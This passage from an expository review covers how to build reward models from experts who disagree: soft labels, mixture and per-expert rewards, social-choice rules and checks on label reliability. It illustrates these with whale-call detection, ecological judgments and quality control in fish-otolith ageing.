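This only restores the information that a majority vote discards. Ten separate labels that split seven to three give ten times the loss of one soft label of 0.7, so a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to either has the same score gap. The disagreement is therefore preserved only if the developer keeps the predicted share and uses it.

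A small panel also gives a poor estimate of the share. If the experts are a random sample from a wider profession, the variance of the share is q(1 − q)/m for m experts, as *Judging with Confidence* (2025) shows. A four-to-two split has a standard error of 0.19 and a six-to-three split one of 0.16. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 at the same two-to-one ratio would take about 89 experts. If only the panel members' own standards count, the share is exact.

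Dubus, Cazau and colleagues (2024), in *From citizen science to AI models*, used soft labels to train detectors of blue-whale calls. One expert and 19 volunteers searched 100 ten-minute underwater recordings from the southern Indian Ocean for two types of call. The volunteers had no experience with such recordings and had attended a one-hour online training session. They drew boxes around the calls on spectrograms, pictures of sound with time on one axis and pitch on the other. The researchers cut the recordings into 50-second sections and labeled each with the share of volunteers who had marked a call in it.

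Isolated, clear calls had a soft label of 1. Two calls near sudden noises had labels of 0.68 and 0.78, and most volunteers missed one faint call. The expert had marked a call in all of these examples.

The researchers trained neural networks on the labels and tested them on recordings from other sites, which other experts had labeled. Networks trained on a single volunteer's labels varied widely. For the D-call, which is easy to confuse with other short sounds, 13 of the 19 networks performed nearly as well as the one trained on the expert's labels, and six did very badly. Combining 13 volunteers' labels removed most of this variation. But soft labels did no better than a majority vote. Average performance differed by about 0.01 on a scale up to 1, neither method was consistently ahead, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

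That result is unsurprising for an identification task. A whale either called or it didn't, so a label of 0.68 measures how hard the call was to hear, which is of little use to the detector. If the question were whether a wetland is healthy, the same label of 0.68 could mean that a third of the panel applies a different standard.

Two volunteers also seem to have misunderstood what a D-call was. One marked only 12% of the calls the expert had found, and only 22% of the other's marks matched the expert's. Two people can shift a soft label by at most 0.11 on a panel of 19, but by up to 0.33 on a panel of six.

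### Ranges of scores and groups of experts

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, offered an early alternative to the single score. Their model gives each item a range of scores, either as a bell curve with a mean μ and a spread σ or as a list of possible scores with a probability for each. In the bell-curve version,

P(a over b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

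where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both spreads are 0.5, a wins 92% of comparisons. If both spreads are 2, it wins only 64%. The method can learn the spreads without knowing who gave which label, because a divisive item wins and loses less predictably than its average score would suggest.

The researchers tested this on a case where they knew the cause of the conflict. In a public dataset of chatbot responses, half the comparisons recorded which response was more helpful and half recorded which was less harmful, but the model's input did not include which question the labeller had answered. The share of the variation in scores that came from differences between the responses was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the two together. Mixing two fairly coherent standards had therefore produced what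 looked like noise. This is good evidence that this can happen, but not of how often it happens among experts who all answer the same question.

A range of scores does not show which experts score high and which score low. Siththaranjan and colleagues count irrational and noisy choices among the hidden influences that widen the range, so a meadow that the panel disagrees about because of differing values can look the same as one that is hard to assess.

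A mixture model goes further and learns a separate reward for each group. *MiCRo* (2025) combines K Bradley–Terry models,

P(a over b) = Σ_k w_k · σ(r_k(a) − r_k(b)),

where r_k is the reward of group k, w_k is its weight and σ here stands for the Bradley–Terry curve. The weights can change with the prompt. In ecology they might change with the habitat, if experts divide over meadows and agree about reefs.

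Suppose 60% of ecologists put *a* ahead of *b* by a score gap of 2, and 40% put *b* ahead by the same gap. The first group chooses *a* 88% of the time and the second chooses it 12% of the time, so *a* wins 58% of all comparisons. A single Bradley–Terry fit would give a gap of 0.31 in favour of *a*. The mixture model can recover the two strong, opposite preferences if the data contain enough information to tell the groups apart.

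Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person is not enough for that. A profession whose members are indifferent between cover and rare species will split 50–50 on a pair of meadows, and so will one evenly divided between people who strongly prefer cover and people who strongly prefer rare species. With two such pairs per expert, nearly everyone in the divided profession chooses cover both times or rare species both times, while indifferent experts choose one of each about half the time. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify which types of preference exist and how common each is.

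Small panels may gain little from a mixture model. *PrefMoE* (2026) compared a mixture with a single network on simulated movement tasks, keeping the total number of comparisons fixed. The mixture had a negligible advantage with 10 annotators and a substantial one with 100. *PrefMoE* attributes this to the ten annotators having fairly similar preferences, so a mixture might help more with a panel of eight chosen for their opposing views. Even then, a group might contain only one or two people, who would be simpler to model individually.

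### A reward for each expert

A system can model each expert individually and still use what it has learned from the others. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses LoRe, which learns a few reward components that everyone shares and then a set of weights for each person. If the components were plant cover and rare species, the two ecologists at the start of this section would have weights of (1, 0.25) and (0.5, 1). A new expert needs to make only a few comparisons, because the model already has the components and only has to fit the weights. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) does something similar for rankings. Each assessor has their own order of preference, which may leave some pairs unranked, and the model pulls all of these orders towards a central one.

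Statisticians call this pull shrinkage. For a single number, such as the mark an expert typically gives to a certain kind of site, the estimate is

w × (the expert's own average) + (1 − w) × (the panel's mean), with w = n / (n + σ²/τ²).

Here n is the number of labels from this expert. The noise variance σ² measures how much one expert's labels scatter around their own standard, and the between-expert variance τ² measures how much the standards differ. The average of n labels has an error variance of σ²/n, so w equals τ²/(τ² + σ²/n), the share of the observed variation between experts that comes from real differences.

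With σ² = 1 and τ² = 0.25, the ratio σ²/τ² is 4. An expert's own data get a weight of 0.2 after one label, 0.5 after 4 and 0.9 after 36. Suppose the panel's mean is 3 and one expert's own average is 4. The estimate for that expert is 3.5 with 4 labels and 3.9 with 36. If the experts' standards were closer together, with τ² = 0.05, it would take 20 labels to reach a weight of 0.5 and 180 to reach 0.9.

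When each expert has a separate reward, more labels from a dissenter therefore bring their learned reward closer to their own standard. In a reliability model, those extra labels would only strengthen the evidence that the dissenter deserves little weight.

For a panel of six to nine experts, the number of labels per person is often the easier requirement to meet. The three psychiatrists in the mental-health study rated 360 responses each, which would give each psychiatrist's own data a weight of 0.99 at these variances. But 36 labels are enough to estimate only one number per expert. An expert's standard may include separate weights for cover, rare species and water quality, and these may differ between habitats. Each weight needs its own data.

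τ² is harder to estimate, because only six to nine people are available to show how much experts differ. Even if standards follow a bell curve and the researchers know each panel member's standard exactly, an estimate of 0.25 from six experts is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.10 to 1.5. With nine experts, the range is 0.11 to 0.92. For a panel of six, the right weight could be anywhere between 0.28 and 0.86 after 4 labels, and between 0.78 and 0.98 after 36. Researchers with a small panel should therefore collect enough labels from each member that the exact amount of shrinkage hardly matters.

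Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tested the formula on 1,394 people who had each rated between 6 and 144 chatbot responses out of 100. A shared reward model scored the responses, and a separate adjustment for each person converted its scores into predictions of that person's ratings. Using one adjustment for everybody (pooling) gave a typical prediction error of 25.5 points. Fitting each person separately reduced the error to 23.7, and shrinking the separate fits towards the mean reduced it to 23.3, which is 8.6% lower than pooling. Shrinkage did worse than pooling at around three ratings per person and better from five upwards. Separate fits without shrinkage needed 20 ratings per person to match pooling.

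These gains came mostly from learning how generously each person marks. Raj's adjustment can stretch or shift the scale, but it doesn't change anyone's ranking of the responses, except in rare cases when the fitted stretch is negative. It could correct for a strict psychiatrist but could not represent an ecologist who ranks meadows by rare species. The adjustment also made predictions worse for 28% of the people. Shrinkage is strongest for people with the fewest ratings, so a specialist on a panel who visits only a few sites would end up closest to the average. Raj also proves that not knowing τ² adds little error when there are many raters, but for nine raters the proof allows more than three times the ideal error, even with very precise labels.

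### Choosing how to act on several rewards

Once each expert or group has its own reward, somebody still has to decide what the system should do. Suppose a panel of seven considers three plans for a wetland. Four members favour dense cover and three favour rare species:

| Plan | Score from each of the four | Score from each of the three | Mean | Lowest score | First choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
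| A | 6 | 1 | 3.9 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 4.6 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 5.6 | 3 | 3 |

Plan C has the highest mean, plan B is best for whichever group fares worst, and plan A wins a vote. The labels cannot show which of these rules is right.

The rules also need different information. Taking the mean assumes that a point from one expert is worth the same as a point from another, but comparisons don't determine the scale of each expert's reward. If the three rare-species experts simply use bigger numbers and the developer halves their scores, the mean selects B and the worst-off rule selects C. The vote still selects A because it uses only each expert's ranking, which leaves out how strongly each expert feels.

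Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should treat this openly as a problem of social choice, the field that studies how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. Standard reward learning already combines people's preferences, but in a way that is hard to see. A standard fit ranks items by a known voting rule, the Borda count. In the paper's example, 23 voters rank three options, and the winner depends on the rule. C wins if options earn points according to their place in each ranking. A wins if the option with the fewest first places drops out and its supporters' votes pass to their next choice. B wins under a third rule, which compares the options in pairs and, when the majorities form a circle, drops the narrowest majority. Every rule also has drawbacks. Kenneth Arrow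 proved in 1951 that only a dictatorship can satisfy a short list of reasonable-looking conditions for turning individual rankings into a group ranking.

They propose that several people rank the same outputs and that the developer combine the rankings by a stated rule before training a reward model on the result. Alternatively, the developer can model each person's ratings first and then combine the predicted ratings. Either way, outsiders can see the rule and object to it.

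Social choice theory can show what each rule sacrifices, but it cannot settle who should sit on the panel or whether all members should count equally. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether more experienced evaluators should have more weight. It seems clear that they should when the task is naming a species. Experience is a much weaker reason for extra weight when the dispute is over what makes a wetland healthy, because even a veteran who favors dense cover is expressing a preference.

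The rule can also affect the labels experts give. Suppose two experts think an output deserves a 6 and report that, while a third thinks it deserves a 3. If the developer takes the mean, the third expert can report 0 and pull the result from 5 down to 4, closer to their own view. Taking the median removes this incentive, because the result is 6 whether the third expert reports 3 or 0. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, was an early method to use the worst-off rule. It trains the system for the group that the learned reward serves least well. This protects minorities, but it also lets a group gain influence by making itself look badly served.

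Some tasks do not require choosing a single best response. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge chatbot responses to 107 questions about matters such as religion, language and work. Each question came with three responses. Three participants marked each response as acceptable or not, with a short reason, and could accept as many as they liked. For 85 of the questions (79%), at least two responses each had the approval of two or more of the three participants. A method that keeps only the most popular response would discard the others. For example, the third response came top on only 14 questions, although a majority accepted it on 73.

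The 79% of questions with two or more majority-approved responses reflects how willing participants were to accept responses in general, and is no evidence that particular questions have several valid answers. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If each of them had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would still have had two or more responses with majority approval. The written reasons are better evidence. On a question about workplace solidarity over Gaza, all three judges accepted a response with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. The count of top responses depends partly on how the researchers broke ties, because 44 questions had no unique winner.

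Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, and an ordinary one can give two acceptable responses similarly high scores, so it would not necessarily discard the runners-up. Their more useful point is that two experts who find both answers acceptable may pick different ones when forced to choose, and the data then record a conflict that neither of them feels. A chatbot's developers can address this by keeping both answers, but a wetland can have only one water level at a time, so its managers will still need a rule for choosing it.

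### Separating slips from values

The main objection to keeping experts' judgments separate is that it preserves their mistakes along with their values. If an ecologist misreads a form and gives a dissenting label, it looks the same as a label based on a different standard. The damage depends on the decision rule: under a mean, one careless expert out of seven has a seventh of the influence, but under the worst-off rule that expert's low scores can decide the outcome.

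Having an expert judge the same pairs again can show whether their disagreement comes from mistakes or a different standard, even with only ten pairs. Suppose an expert disagreed with the rest of the panel on ten pairs and judges them again some weeks later. If the expert shares the panel's standard but makes mistakes 20% of the time, about two of the ten dissenting answers should recur. If the expert holds a different standard and applies it correctly 90% of the time, about nine should recur. An expert who was only making mistakes would repeat six or more of the dissenting answers less than 1% of the time.

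Chew and colleagues applied this reasoning to a dataset in which four annotators had judged whether one sentence followed from the other in 500 pairs, explaining each label in writing. Two months later, the annotators reviewed all the labels and explanations blind, including their own. A typical annotator departed from the consensus on roughly 18% of labels but rejected only about 7% of their own, so annotators seem to have stood by many of their dissenting labels. With only four annotators, though, the 7% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 21%. Reading their own explanations also made it easier for annotators to agree with themselves than answering afresh would have.

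Raj's data support the same conclusion. Adjustments learned from people's earlier ratings still reduced the error on their later ratings by 7.6%, so at least the differences in how people use the scale are not just momentary.

However, an inconsistent answer is not always a mistake. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) describes an expert who labelled the same texts repeatedly, dividing them in nearly the same places each time but giving the segments different labels, including where more than one reading was legitimate. An ecologist who is torn between cover and rare species may also choose differently on different days. Treating both answers as errors would discard a real feature of the ecologist's judgment. A reward that ranks the two meadows about equally would describe that judgment better.

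A consistent answer may reflect a mistake rather than a value. The volunteer who misunderstood what a D-call sounds like would probably make the same mistakes a month later, and so would an ecologist who had learned the wrong name for a sedge. Repeated judgments can show that a difference is stable, but explaining it usually requires asking for reasons, as the researchers did when they interviewed the psychiatrists.

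## The view that the labels are badly measured: repeats, reference sets and clearer questions

A separate reward for each expert is only worth learning if the expert's labels reflect something that lasts beyond the labelling session. Suppose an ecologist tends to choose whichever meadow appears on the left of the screen. Giving this expert more weight, less weight or a separate reward will not help, because the labels reflect the screen layout. On the third view, researchers should find out what the labels measure before deciding how to combine them.

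Poorly worded instructions can do more harm than carelessness. A leading word pushes everyone's answers the same way, and a reliability model would count the resulting agreement as evidence of accuracy. If the word affected only some experts, a model with separate rewards would fit the effect as a difference in values.

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish genuine preferences from three other kinds of answer. A non-attitude comes from someone who has no opinion but answers because the form requires it. A constructed preference is one a person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A measurement artefact comes from the task itself, for instance when someone misreads the scale. Statisticians could model all four kinds as noise with extra parameters, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the four need different remedies.

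Bad labels are also hard to notice after training. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly reversed some of the labels in a public preference dataset and trained reward models on the result. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly by only 0.9 percentage points. For the smaller of two models, reversing 16% halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses. With half the labels reversed, picking the highest-scoring of 64 responses was no better than picking one at random, yet the reward model's score for the chosen response kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

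### Ratings of nearly identical items

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses. In PluriHarms, people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful requests to a chatbot were. The researchers used software to measure how similar the prompts were in meaning, and paired similar prompts that the same person had judged. The cut-off was 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of such differences.

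By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. Both figures include many cases in which nobody contradicted themselves. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical responses. In the other 71, a person scored two different responses to practically the same prompt and may have liked one better. The paper also reports that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs. This figure seems to come from a larger pool of about 44,000 pairs, in which the rate stays near 55% even when the prompts are identical. Differences between the responses may explain much of this inconsistency.

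The PluriHarms figure of 36% has a different problem. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers considered only three of these pairs equivalent. In the other four, they expected one prompt to score higher, such as the more graphic of two requests for a story about cruelty to a cat. For these four pairs, their closer analysis treats a gap of more than 15 points in the expected direction as consistent. The 36% figure includes 106 such answers, which make up 44% of the 240 answers counted as inconsistent.

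The remaining evidence is worrying. On the three equivalent pairs, 29% of people's scores differed by more than 15 points between the two wordings, and 17% by more than 30. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. Some of these gaps may reflect real differences in meaning, since the average scores for the two reactor prompts differed by 15 points and a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

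In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent pairs were exact repeats, with the same prompt, response and chatbot. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps finding it balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, were classed as non-attitudes, partly because the definition counts trivial content as a sign of a non-attitude. The search also started from pairs whose scores differed by 15 points, so it doesn't show how often people give the same score when they rate the same thing again.

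Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency changes the combined verdict. They report that filtering out the less consistent annotators reverses the majority's judgment of whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. For this test, however, they measured inconsistency without repeats, dividing the variance of each person's scores within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by the variance of a random selection of that person's scores. A high ratio counts as inconsistent, so the measure penalizes annotators who carefully separate mild requests from severe ones within a theme and favors those who give every request in it a 95.

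The 13-point gap is therefore weak evidence that unstable answers distort the result, but it is a good reason to be careful about filtering out "inconsistent" people. In this dataset, such a filter would also remove many of the more permissive people, so a developer who used it for quality control would make the reward stricter without meaning to. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

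### Repeating the same comparison

The simplest test is to show people the same pair again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days to judge 75 pairs of chatbot responses again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response for 51 pairs (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, so the researchers kept only the strong preferences for their reward model. With so few comparisons, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six.

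The 68% has two very different explanations. If people have a preference about every pair but each answer misses it 20% of the time, two answers will match in

0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases.

If they have a firm preference about 36% of the pairs and toss a coin for the rest, two answers will match in

0.36 + 0.64/2 = 68% of cases.

More labels would recover the preferences in the first case, but in the second there is no preference to recover for most pairs. Two answers per pair are too few to distinguish these cases. Ten could be enough, because the first case would produce splits of around eight to two, and the second would produce a mixture of unanimous and roughly even splits.

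Some questions produce much steadier answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were and later saw some of the pairs again in reverse order. Their ratings were highly stable, perhaps because similarity is closer to a factual question than preference is.

When people judge unfamiliar text quickly, the reasons they give afterwards are poor evidence of why they chose as they did. Wu had 50 people choose the better of two chatbot responses and then justify their choice. In four trials each, the next page secretly showed the response they had rejected and described it as their choice. They did not object to 91% of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. Their original choices may still have been sincere, since nobody asked them to choose again. Experts who have applied a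 standard for years may also know their reasons better.

### Beliefs about the system

Even a careful and stable answer can measure something other than the expert's values. Suppose a self-driving car can take a short route along a cliff or a longer one inland. A person who trusts the car to steer perfectly will prefer the cliff route, while someone with the same values but less trust will prefer the inland one.

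*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such beliefs affect labels. Some participants first watched a simulated car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some saw no video. All participants then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. After quality checks and balancing, each group had 46 people. Those who saw the crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who saw the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that participants were extremely confident about, so the result may not hold for less confident answers.

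In a simulation, the judge's beliefs about how reliably the agent moved affected the results of training. The agent had to cross a grid to a goal without falling off a cliff, and it sometimes took a random step. When the chance of a random step was 50%, labels from a simulated judge who knew this led to an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 when the judge assumed perfect control. Accurate beliefs usually gave the best result, but when the chance was 10%, labels from the judge who assumed perfect control led to a higher return.

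An ecologist might approve a high water level in a wetland only if the system can control the sluices precisely. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labellers typical recordings of the current system before they judge; showing only its successes would manipulate them.

### Quality control in fish ageing

Fisheries scientists have checked expert judgments for decades. A fish's ear bones, or otoliths, usually add a ring each year, and trained readers count the rings to estimate its age. Scientists use these ages to estimate growth, deaths and stock size, and those estimates inform catch limits. Counting the rings takes judgment because some are faint and others are false, meaning they don't mark a year. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Otolith ageing quality control* sets out three kinds of check: validation, tests for bias and drift, and measures of precision.

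Validation tests a method on fish of known age, such as fish tagged when young or raised in tanks. It shows whether a way of counting rings gives the right age on average, but not whether a particular reader applies it properly. Validation is also difficult. At the Alaska Fisheries Science Center, a US government laboratory, known-age fish have mostly been very young, except for sablefish, so the centre has relied mainly on measuring radioactive decay in the otoliths.

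Precision is easier to check. Kimura and Anderl's *Quality control of age data at the Alaska Fisheries Science Center* describes a rule the centre has applied since 1983, even to its most experienced readers. One reader ages the whole sample, then an experienced colleague ages a random 20% of it without seeing the first reader's ages. They examine any disagreements together through a microscope with two sets of eyepieces and settle on an age, and the first reader repeats part of the work if necessary. For sablefish, which averaged about 11 years old, the two readings matched exactly only 37% of the time.

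Percent agreement reveals little about the kind of errors readers make, though. Suppose two readers each match the reference age on 70 of 100 fish. One is a year too high on 15 of the remaining fish and a year too low on the other 15, while the second is a year too low on all 30. Only the second reader makes the population look younger. A bias plot shows this difference by putting the reference age on the horizontal axis and the average age the reader assigned on the vertical axis. An unbiased reader's points lie along the diagonal, while the points of a reader who misses rings in old fish fall below it at older ages.

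Using a colleague's readings as the reference does not reveal a bias that both readers share. If both overlook the same faint ring, they agree perfectly but record every fish as a year too young. Kimura and Anderl note that Bowker's test, which checks for differences between two readers, also tends to miss this. Re-reading this year's fish does not reveal a slow change either, because the second reader may have changed along with the first. Campana (2023), in a study of 86 years of Icelandic cod ages, also warns that precise ages need not be accurate.

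Laboratories therefore keep old otoliths to read again. *Guidelines and Tools for Age Reading Comparisons* (Eltink, Newton and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes three kinds of collection. A control collection contains ordinary otoliths of unknown age, which experienced readers age again at regular intervals, such as every year. It can reveal drift, even when a whole laboratory has drifted together. An agreed collection contains otoliths to which at least 80% of readers gave the same age. It is useful for training but makes readers look better than they are, because it leaves out the difficult otoliths. A validated collection contains otoliths from fish of known age and is the only kind that can expose a mistake all readers have made from the start.

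### The same checks for preference labels

Most of these procedures carry over to reward learning:

| Fish ageing | Preference labels | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Test the method on fish of known age | Test the factual parts of a judgment against field surveys | Factual mistakes that all experts share |
| A colleague re-reads a random 20% blind | A second expert judges a random 20% without seeing the first answers | Differences between experts |
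| The same reader ages a fish again | Hidden repeats, with the order or wording changed | Unstable answers and effects of presentation |
| Readers age a control collection every year | Experts judge a fixed, representative reference set every year | Drift in one expert or the whole panel |
| Bias plot | Plot each expert's answers against a feature such as plant cover, year by year | The direction of a bias or change |

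The first row has no equivalent for the part of a judgment that depends on values. The microscope session also needs changing, because one expert may give way to the other when they discuss a preference. The developer should therefore keep both original labels alongside any agreed one.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest hidden repeats of 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, and preferably in a different session. For 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add only $250 to the $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. But for someone who gives the same answer 80% of the time, 20 repeats leave a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so experts on a panel of six to nine should each do many more. A fuller version of the check includes rewording 10% to 15% of the items. In the most thorough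 version, people judge 20% to 30% of the items again after one or two weeks and are interviewed about how they understood the criteria.

A reference set has to be large enough that experts don't remember their earlier answers. It should also include difficult and ordinary cases, not just those on which everyone agreed. Eltink and colleagues advise adding new material gradually. This matters for an AI system because its outputs improve, and a set of old, clumsy responses would be little help in measuring how experts judge the current ones.

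How to use the results is less clear. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) had every participant judge the same 20 scenarios twice, choosing suitable actions for a robot, and weighted each person by the share of decisions they repeated. This gives more weight to anyone who applies a rule consistently, even if the rule is wrong. Checking which questions and which experts produce the inconsistency may be more useful. If most experts change their answers about the same pair of meadows, the question may be unclear or the meadows equally good, whereas one expert who changes their answers about everything may be tired or unfamiliar with the task.

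### Eastern Baltic cod

The eastern Baltic cod is a hard test of this approach, because its otoliths show little contrast between summer and winter growth. The *Report of the Study Group on Ageing Issues in Baltic Cod* (2004), from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on fish stocks, describes decades of attempts to make readers consistent. These included expert meetings since 1972, exchanges of otoliths between laboratories, a reference collection of 423 pairs, a set of images with comments and two versions of a manual. A workshop in 1994 found that a western school of readers gave lower ages than an eastern school. The same pattern returned in later years, though the division into two schools was a simplification, because readings also differed between countries and from year to year.

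In one simulation, using the western school's ages gave a much smaller estimate of the spawning stock than using the eastern school's for most of the period. Reeves, who used this stock as a case study, warns that ageing errors can affect almost every input to a stock assessment.

*Challenging ICES age estimation protocols* (Hüssy, Radtke and colleagues, 2016) reviewed about 40 years of this work. Precision had not improved, and significant bias remained both between and within readers. By then, scientists had stopped using ages to assess the stock. This looks like strong evidence against the hope that better protocols will fix expert labels.

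Defenders of quality control can point to Hüssy and colleagues' finding that the laboratories had not followed the full ICES guidelines. A reference collection existed, but nobody had rigorously used it for regular checks on how each country's readings changed over the years.

This reply is only partly convincing. Regular checks could have shown when a laboratory's readings shifted, and perhaps stopped the shift, but without fish of known age they could not have shown which school of thought was right. They also could not have made faint rings visible. Hüssy and colleagues themselves say that validation is urgently needed.

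Heimbrand, Limburg and colleagues (2020), in *Seeking the true time*, measured age differently, by tracing elements such as magnesium and phosphorus, whose concentrations in the otolith rise and fall with the seasons. On a set of otoliths from the Baltic and North Seas, three readers using the chemical method agreed 74% of the time, compared with 51% for six readers counting rings by eye. The chemical method also gave lower ages. It looks promising, but higher agreement among three specialists cannot rule out a shared mistake.

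In the western Baltic, where the rings are easier to read, an ICES exchange traced most of the disagreement to the first winter ring. A Danish reader misidentified it and gave an age one year higher than two German readers, who agreed with each other. Overall agreement was 70%. The organisers considered the problem almost resolved after a further exchange, but *Age validation of juvenile cod in the Western Baltic Sea* (2018) still calls the ages unreliable, mainly because readers interpret that same ring inconsistently.

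### Clearer questions and imposed answers

Some instructions remove disagreement without requiring experts to change their judgments. The Alaskan readers treat January 1 as every fish's birthday, regardless of when it hatched. Without this convention, two readers could see the same rings and report different ages.

Vague criteria often need similar treatment. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Hidden repeats would not reveal this, because each person can apply their own meaning consistently. The researchers recommend concrete criteria with examples, and a separate rating for each quality. Ecologists could likewise record plant cover, rare species and bare ground before giving a meadow an overall mark. Comparing their records would show whether they had seen the same things.

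The overall mark still depends on how much each quality counts. If the instructions are to count rare species double, ecologists who follow them will agree more, including those who think the rule is wrong. Similarly, adopting either the strict psychiatrist's standard or the lenient one's as a rule would have removed much of the disagreement over the mental-health chatbot. A rise in agreement therefore cannot show whether new instructions cleared up a misunderstanding or overrode somebody's judgment.

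To help separate these cases, a developer could ask each expert for both the mark the written rule requires and the mark they would give without it. If the expert's own marks move to match the rule once the expert understands the question, the old wording was probably at fault. If the two marks still differ, and hidden repeats weeks later give the same result, the rule is overriding a stable view. The developer may still have good reason to impose the rule, such as a law that defines what counts as a healthy wetland. But the reward then reflects the law's standard, and the developer should not present it as the experts' judgment.

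## Whether experts disagree about facts or about values

The right response to a disagreement depends on whether it is about facts or values. More evidence can settle a dispute over whether a worm survives pollution, but not one over what counts as a healthy seabed. Two Californian studies help to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart, because ecologists did nearly the same task in both but agreed far more closely in one than in the other.

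### Two panels, one estuary

The worms, clams and small crustaceans in seabed mud cannot easily leave when conditions get worse, so ecologists use them to judge the health of a site. In *The level of agreement among experts applying best professional judgment*, Weisberg, Thompson and colleagues (2008) gave nine ecologists the counts of each animal species in 35 samples from Californian bays. The ecologists also knew the salinity and the texture of the mud, but not the exact location or the level of chemical contamination. They ranked the samples from best to worst within each region and assigned each to one of four categories, from unaffected to severely affected.

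The nine ecologists' rankings had a mean correlation of 0.91. All nine chose the same category for only three samples, but at least two-thirds of them agreed on 94% of the samples. Weisberg and colleagues attribute most of the remaining disagreement to differences in philosophy. Their main example is an invasive mussel that gives other animals more places to live and can therefore increase the number of species. Two ecologists could accept the same facts about the mussel and still disagree about whether such a site is healthy, because one goes by the number of species and the other considers any invaded community damaged.

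The paper's other example is less clearly philosophical. A mature filter feeder can eat the larvae of other species and so keep the species count low. Whether this happened at a given site is a factual question, but whether such a site counts as affected is partly a matter of definition. The paper gives only these examples and no count, so we don't know how much of the disagreement was philosophical.

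Thompson, Weisberg and colleagues (2011), in *Low levels of agreement among experts using best professional judgment*, repeated the exercise in the less salty parts of the San Francisco Estuary and its delta. Eight ecologists judged 20 samples from brackish water, and seven judged 20 from tidal fresh water; five judged both sets. All had at least 20 years of experience, and at least four seem to have also taken part in 2008.

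| | Salty water | Brackish water | Tidal fresh water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation between rankings | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Pairs of experts choosing the same category | 70% | 41% | 39% |
| Pairs more than one category apart | under 1% | 16% | 15% |
| Average number of species per sample | 31 | 14 | 9 |
| Indicator groups that at least half the experts used | 22 | 3 | 0 |

The 0.92 is for the 11 San Francisco samples from 2008, while the figures for wide gaps and indicator groups in salty water come from all 35 samples. The figures for wide gaps in the two fresher habitats come from the individual scores that Thompson and colleagues published. Little of the agreement in those two habitats went beyond chance. Experts who picked categories at random, in the same proportions as the panel, would match about 29% of the time in brackish water and 32% in fresh water, so kappa is about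 0.16 and 0.11, respectively.

### Why agreement fell

One possible cause has nothing to do with knowledge or values. If every expert sees the true condition of a site plus some independent error, the correlation between two experts is

V / (V + E),

where V is the variance of true condition across the sites and E is the variance of one expert's errors. Sites that differ less from each other therefore produce lower correlations, even if the experts are just as accurate. For this alone to bring 0.92 down to 0.38 or 0.29, the spread of true condition would have to shrink to about a fifth. That is not absurd. A standard contamination index peaked at 1.82 in the salty samples and stayed below 0.40 in the others.

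But a narrower range of sites should not make experts disagree more about any one sample, and they disagreed much more. For five of the 20 brackish samples, their answers ranged from undisturbed to highly disturbed. Some experts may have stretched the four categories to fit the samples they had, which would exaggerate small differences. Even so, they would have had to stretch the categories a lot to raise the share of pairs with wide gaps from almost none to one in six.

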